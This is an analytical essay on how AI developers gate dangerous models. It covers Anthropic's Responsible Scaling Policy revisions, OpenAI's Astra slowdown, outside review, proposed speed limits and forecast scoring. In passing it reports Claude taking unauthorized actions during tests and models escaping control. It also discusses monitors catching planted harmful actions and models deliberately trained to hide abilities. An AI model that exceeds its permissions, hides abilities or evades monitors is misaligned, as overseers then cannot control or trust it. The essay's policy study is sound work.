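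Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, gave a fuller account the same month. Building the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to run them without making Claude slow or expensive, other staff had to deal with customers whose requests were wrongly blocked, and the outside platforms that offer Claude had to follow the same basic rules. These people had different managers and other priorities. The published goal gave them a reason to cooperate, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to misuse without it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

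This is good evidence that the policy changed what people at Anthropic worked on, because it comes from someone who saw it happen and admits to doubts. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers would not exist without the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies later built similar classifiers, so there is no obvious comparison group. Anthropic counts the imitation as a further success, but companies that faced the same danger might have built the same defenses anyway.

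The effect on security was mixed. Staff concentrated on preventing theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. When a policy requires a particular safeguard at a threshold, the company has a reason to prepare that safeguard even if another would reduce the risk more.

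The policy was much less useful when the target was out of reach. People at Anthropic expected the next safety levels to require protection against theft by governments. The company cites a report in which RAND, an American research organization, calls the strongest such security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky recalls that staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

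Since February 2026 Anthropic has published goals of that kind without promising to pause if it misses them. One was to find jailbreaks in-house at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 87 days early, after expressing only moderate confidence that it would succeed. A company can apparently meet a difficult goal without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic chose this goal and graded the result itself, and the work relied on automation, which was improving quickly anyway.

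### Pressure on the assessment

Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky also wrote that this strict rule put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

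This matters even when everyone is honest. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth adding at any probability above 2%, but a halt was worth it only above 50%. If reporting that the model has crossed the threshold automatically triggers a halt, staff who weigh the consequences will want much more evidence before they report it. At a probability of 30%, the same people with the same test results would report a crossing if it triggered only safeguards, but no crossing if it triggered a halt.

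Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because he worked on these assessments and the admission is awkward for his employer, although it also helped his case for removing the rule. His assurance that none of the decisions were unreasonable is less credible, because he advised on the policy himself and outsiders can't see all the evidence behind them. GovAI, an AI policy research group, describes the same incentive, but it is reporting Anthropic's reasoning and has no separate evidence.

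In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions would have made its models look safer. Taking the best of several attempts can make a large difference, since a model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underrated its models. Nothing suggests that anyone left the techniques out on purpose, but the test results alone would not show whether someone had.

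Anthropic has made unwelcome findings too. It treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly over the biology threshold in May 2025, but the safeguards were ready by then, so the finding was easy to act on. A more surprising finding came on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

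The filing fits Karnofsky's argument that people report danger more freely when doing so has less serious consequences for them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing it. By November 2026, that level of security was only a recommendation for the whole industry. But this is one case, and the models had also become much better. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose risks to investors.

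### Changing the rules

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to see which rules moved, and when.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and replicate without human help leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser threshold |
| October 2024 | Informal estimates replace the fixed sixfold margin, and the testing interval grows from three months to six | Looser testing |
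| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programs | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead | Looser testing |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Looser safeguard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the pause commitment and the lower research threshold, and adds regular risk reports | Looser rules, more disclosure |
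| April and July 2026 | Anthropic rewords the remaining research threshold | Mostly harder to cross |

Anthropic's change to its replication threshold may have been an honest correction. The company had introduced the threshold partly as a stand-in while it worked out which threats mattered, and later decided that the level of ability it described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which by version 2.2 was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would "aim" to have ASL-3 security, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. That is a weaker duty than the original one, but the company was not simply loosening its rules, because the revision that replaced the threshold also added one for AI research.

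The change to the security standard is harder to defend because of its timing. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a government from the threats that standard covers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only sophisticated insiders who worked for a government. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk.

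That argument leaves out that an employee who stole the weights could post them online. This would permanently give everyone an unguarded model, whereas the company can often fix a jailbreak. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about what the standard covered, and he thinks that stopping a skilled employee with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The edit therefore brought the written standard closer to what Anthropic could achieve by the release. It is the clearest case in the changelog of a company relaxing a safeguard standard just as it needed to meet that standard. It does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version, which was ambiguous.

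The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic stopped describing its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It also dropped the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks earlier, it had said that this threshold was getting harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold it kept, for AI that fits two years of progress into one, is much higher.

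Karnofsky had been pushing since February 2025 for Anthropic to rewrite its policy, so Opus 4.6 did not prompt the rewrite, although the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic also published a report on that model's risk of sabotage, and the new policy has a separate category for AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage. But the company gave up its duty to make a convincing case before going ahead.

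Anthropic then reworded the research threshold in April and again in July. In April it specified that AI's overall progress had to double, not researchers' productivity. Suppose AI tools let each researcher do twice as much, but a shortage of chips limits the gain in overall progress to 40%. The company would meet a threshold based on productivity but fall well short of one based on overall progress. On its website Anthropic said that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". Anthropic announced in November that it had met the reworded threshold, so the edits at most delayed the announcement, though a critic could reasonably suspect that the company changed the threshold because its models were approaching it.

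OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their policies less often. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a danger alongside cyberattack and weapons. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a closely related danger, harmful manipulation, to its framework in September 2025. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it decided what to do with Astra, so its next revision has the same timing problem as Anthropic's edit about insiders.

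### The argument over broken promises

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should never have seemed to promise a pause. He argues that nobody can foresee which commitments will still make sense in two years, and that a bad one distorts a company's priorities and its assessments of risk. He also thinks pausing alone would achieve little, because while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, the company would look alarmist and its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause entirely, but says he can't describe the right situations for one well enough to commit to it in advance.

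Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to such risks would alarm people less than a pause would. After studying the policy more closely, they took a more positive view. The old commitment to pause had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 it also covered a rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits, with more disclosure, to a promise it would not keep.

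Critics still object that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. They also say it could have made some modest promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the policy quietly later, but he still considers it a broken promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still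 hold the company to account for making the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote that he had never trusted it.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke faith, and he has the better case. The policy's text gave the company a way out, but senior employees described the commitment as firm, and the company benefited when people believed them. That does not mean Anthropic should have kept the rule, as Habryka and Karnofsky agree. But dropping it makes the company's next promise harder to trust. Karnofsky replies that revising the policy took a year of hard work, so the company can't change it on a whim. But a year is short for a rule about models that did not yet exist when the company wrote it. Outsiders can treat such a policy as a forecast of what the company will do, and they now have reason to be less confident in that forecast.

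### What OpenAI's pause showed

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its development because of this sort of policy. In August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. Axios reported that the company's framework required the slowdown, and that it might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models over cyberattack risks.

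Whether that proves him wrong depends partly on what counts as significant. OpenAI restarted its large training run three weeks after the announcement and released Astra within four. When Anthropic later delayed a model by six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that standard, three or four weeks is a significant delay, even though part of OpenAI's work continued.

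It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the policy, because OpenAI had just dealt with the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underscored the urgency. Without the incident, OpenAI might have interpreted the same framework less strictly. The pause refutes the claim that no company would ever slow down under such a policy, but it does not show that a company would stop for many months because of test results alone.

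The episode also counts somewhat against Karnofsky's claim that strict rules distort assessments. OpenAI had a rule requiring a halt at the Critical level, yet it announced within a day that it could not rule that level out. But it did not publicly state that Astra was at the Critical level until it could also state that the safeguards were good enough for release. An outsider can't tell whether the tests took that long or whether the company reached the firm conclusion more easily once it would no longer prevent release.

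His prediction about rivals looked right at first. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by September 1 Anthropic had also paused some training, after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests. Reassigned teams had to meet security conditions before returning to their usual work. The stated cause was Anthropic's own incidents, so its pause is little evidence that one company's pause encourages another's.

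Researchers at GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's new framework will be a more important test of that concern. OpenAI still had its halt rule in August, and the rule had at least some influence. If the new framework removes the rule without adding anything comparable, the concern will have been justified.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development, though he still called stopping it "infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its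 next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic's policy did not require this delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without binding itself, but it also means the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from going ahead. The six-week delay is costly by Amodei's account, but it is not a long pause. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect serious harm to the business, although other factors may have moved the price. Two days later, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term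 cost, but still considered its safety standards "woefully inadequate".

Amodei's essay also gives a rough measure of how much competition limits what one company will do alone. He proposed that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, about 16% to 23% as long.

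## Designs that limit the damage from wrong forecasts

Forecasts of dangerous AI ability will probably stay unreliable for some time, so it is worth designing gates that do less harm when a forecast is wrong. Most of these designs reduce mistaken permissions but add delay, expense or extra refusals. The evidence that they work is mostly thin.

### Smaller steps

An irreversible decision does less damage if people can make it in parts and learn from each part. OpenAI did this with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It first gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. If OpenAI had misjudged those abilities, only the testers would have had them at first, and the company could have cut off their access.

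Other defenders had to wait, and OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

In the first stage of a release, a company learns much more about problems that ordinary users run into, such as needless refusals, than about misuse. If one user in 10,000 is planning a serious attack, a first stage with 500 randomly chosen users has only about a 5% chance of including an attacker, and a group of vetted testers has an even smaller chance. A first stage without any attacks is therefore weak evidence that general release will be safe, and the company still has to pay people to try to misuse the model.

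Astra's safeguards may produce better evidence about mistaken refusals. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before it continues. OpenAI could count how often users consider the pause needless, although users who want the task finished aren't neutral. When a developer's own software is running Astra, the task simply stops.

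### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. The last column of the table adds the highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the reviewing doctor found no errors.

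| Patients | What the doctor does | If the AI prescribes wrongly | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | The doctor can stop it | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterward | The patient may already be using the drug | 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Nobody may notice | Depends on the sample |

These limits assume that the doctor catches every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

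The doctor checks most closely at the start, when nobody knows how well the system works. The final stage saves most of the doctor's time but is a much weaker check. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, the doctor checks a sample of 20, and a software update introduces a fault that makes four of the 400 wrong. The sample will include a wrong prescription in only about 19% of weeks, so the fault has a 44% chance of going unnoticed for a month.

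The stages depend on the number of patients, not errors. A system that the doctor corrected 20 times in the first 100 cases would move on as quickly as one that needed no corrections, unless the pilot's separate safety protocol prevents it. A stricter rule might allow at most one correction in the first 100 cases. That would hold back a system with a true error rate of 5% about 96% of the time, but it would also hold back one with an error rate of 1%, which might be good enough, about 26% of the time.

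The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes particular state rules for the pilot, and this permission ends after 12 months unless the state extends it. The agreement explicitly does not endorse the technology, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under any law it leaves in place.

Acne suits this approach because the wrong cream usually does mild harm that shows up quickly, and the patient can stop using it. Stages help much less when a single mistaken permission could cause a catastrophe. The pilot shows how to write such a rule, but it is only about two months old and doesn't yet provide evidence that the rule works.

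### When a second opinion adds information

A second assessor protects against mistakes that the first one makes alone. Suppose that each of two assessors wrongly clears a share e of dangerous models, and that a model needs both clearances. The share that both wrongly clear is:

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each assessor wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models, the results are:

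| Correlation | Dangerous models that both clear |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Assessors who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two assessors each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous models. Both use a test that 80 of these models recognize, so both miss those 80. Each assessor's other 20 misses are independent and rarely overlap. The second assessor therefore catches only about 20 of the first assessor's 100 mistakes.

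A less accurate second assessor might miss 200 of the 1,000 but use different evidence, so that the two assessors' errors are unrelated. Together they would miss only 20. Different evidence can therefore matter more than accuracy when choosing a second assessor.

Two assessors who nearly always agree may both be excellent, or they may share a blind spot. A company can check by giving them cases with known answers, such as a model that staff have deliberately trained to hide an ability. The second assessor should also write down a judgment before seeing the first one's.

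As with the two doctors in an assisted dying case, the price of independence is more mistaken refusals.

### Outside review at Anthropic

Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, and must have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve each reviewer. Reviewers see nearly all of the report and can publish their disagreements.

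The rules for when a review is required are much narrower. Anthropic has to get one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, a power it gained in April 2026. Otherwise, a model could greatly help people make biological weapons without triggering a required review.

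Anthropic's November announcements make the review rule harder to apply. The company told investors that it had met the research threshold, but judged that its newest model had not. Since the rule refers to models, Anthropic may not yet have to provide a review.

The outside review also comes late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before they send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers can expose a mistaken permission but cannot block it. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes to complete reviews earlier.

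Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. They could notice a weak test before anyone relies on it. But evaluators who work inside a company for long may come to share its assumptions, which would make them more likely to make the same mistakes as the company.

Independent experts are also scarce. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which argues that governments should verify what AI companies disclose, lists a writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the new jobs affected the report. Still, Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest don't explicitly exclude a reviewer who hopes to work there.

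Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers find real problems. For example, the reviewers who assessed Anthropic's public evidence on Mythos 5.1 noticed that it relied heavily on exercises with human participants. Nobody has shown that such a review changed a release decision.

### Commitments tied to competitors

A company that expects its rivals to go ahead may not stop, even for a well-reviewed forecast. Some promises in Anthropic's policy therefore depend on what its competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

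| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' precautions, and delay as needed |
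| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the others and describes the race that people worry about most. The commitments also take effect only when there is clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. If nobody knows how careful a rival is, Anthropic may proceed by default. This avoids pauses that achieve nothing, but makes it more likely that Anthropic will be allowed to proceed when it should not be.

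### Does marginal risk justify going ahead?

Anthropic set these conditions because it believes that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic may therefore justify a decision partly by its marginal risk, which is the risk the decision adds beyond what other developers' models already pose.

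This argument holds when criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, because one more such model adds little danger. But it fails when each model creates a separate danger. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. If one company stops, the total risk falls from 4.9% to 3.9%, so stopping removes almost all of the risk from that company's model even though the other four keep running theirs.

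Anthropic defines the argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's risk is unavoidable only if Anthropic can't affect it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race too. Amodei himself defends the company by arguing that its example pulls rivals toward better safety practices. If Anthropic has that much influence, it can hardly treat its rivals' speed as fixed. Amodei concedes that a company can set such an example without being in the lead, though he thinks the example is then less effective.

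When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it has to compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties let outsiders examine the argument, but they don't limit how often the company can use it. Marginal risk can justify releasing a model that adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do, but it is a poor reason to run a model that might cause harm by acting on its own. If every company relies on marginal risk, they can all end up worse off even if each is right about the others, which is a reason to agree on common limits.

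### Proposals for shared limits

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

The most specific design is the speed limit, which would legally require the kind of waiting period that Anthropic is trying. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends allows four to six. At today's pace, a 14-day wait would have added at most a fifth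 to the 69 days between the system card for Mythos 5.1 and the release of Mythos 5.2. The wait would matter far more if AI cut that interval to a few days.

A wait of fixed length ends on a set date whatever the tests have found, so it is not itself a gate. It gives testers time, but 14 days is too short for the kind of laboratory trial that took 57 days in Boston. Lawmakers would also have to define which models count as new, or a company could avoid the wait by calling each new model an update.

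Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race in September, when its chief executive, Amodei, first proposed slowing it. A slower race could preserve a leader's advantage, which is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace but isn't an objection to a law. Anthropic's own policy says third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether the arguments are adequate.

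OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and incident reporting.

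The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, in which lower is better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

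Perplexity is easy to measure and changes gradually, but like training compute it is only a proxy for danger. A model could become much better at cyberattack by practicing hacking tasks without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. The score also depends on the text that testers choose, so developers would need to agree on that too. OpenAI suggested basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more closely tied to the danger. Testers could measure this by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch.

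Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. For now he is right, because a limit can't stop anyone until someone specifies where it is. But the rule about safeguards would be valuable if developers adopted it, because it puts the burden of proof on them, so an inconclusive test would hold a model back.

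The Paris Call has more signers but weaker commitments. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on November 9. The list does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. Signers promise to develop a common framework for evaluations and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that forecasts a low risk can decide that it needs little checking.

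Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it doesn't cover weights that a developer has already published. The declaration sets no deadlines and no maximum level of risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration's most useful part may be the promise of standard formats, since outsiders can't compare companies' forecasts while each company reports them differently.

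### Recording forecasts and scoring them later

Correcting a forecaster's errors requires a record of forecasts that could be proved wrong. AI companies usually publish verdicts, such as a finding that a model is below a threshold. They could instead record a probability, the exact event it refers to and the date when someone will check it. For example, staff might give an 85% chance that no outsider will find a jailbreak that works on most biological weapons questions within six months.

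One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a company is 90% sure that each of ten models is below a threshold, and three turn out to be above it. Its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A forecast of 50% for every model would have scored the same, and a forecast of 70% would have scored 0.21.

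A few dozen forecasts can expose serious overconfidence. A forecaster who is 95% confident in each of 20 forecasts has less than a 2% chance of making four or more errors if they are right 95% of the time, but a 59% chance if they are right only 80% of the time. Companies release too few models to collect 20 major verdicts quickly, so they should also forecast smaller events, such as the next model's test scores or the number of security incidents in a quarter.

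Researchers learned from recorded numerical forecasts that cancer specialists were well calibrated about survival and that experts had expected too much of AI in the Boston biology trial.

Permission based on a forecast should also expire on a set date unless someone renews it. A finding about an AI model can become wrong when users get better tools or when the developer updates the model without changing its name. Renewal takes time and money, and it can become a formality if the person renewing profits from it, as with some hospice certifications. Ending permission also can't undo an irreversible action, so an expiry date is useful for a hosted model but not for published weights.

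Anthropic already does something similar to scoring forecasts. In its Risk Reports, it must discuss whether decisions it made between reports to use certain powerful models internally still look reasonable. But the company assesses its own decisions in words rather than numbers, and a decision can be reasonable even if it rests on a badly calibrated forecast.

Safeguards can hide whether a forecast was right, so a company should have people examine a random sample of both blocked and allowed requests. Staff may also understate the danger if a high estimate could delay a launch or appear in a lawsuit. Forecasters should work separately from the people who want the release, and submit their numbers before they learn what anyone else thinks.
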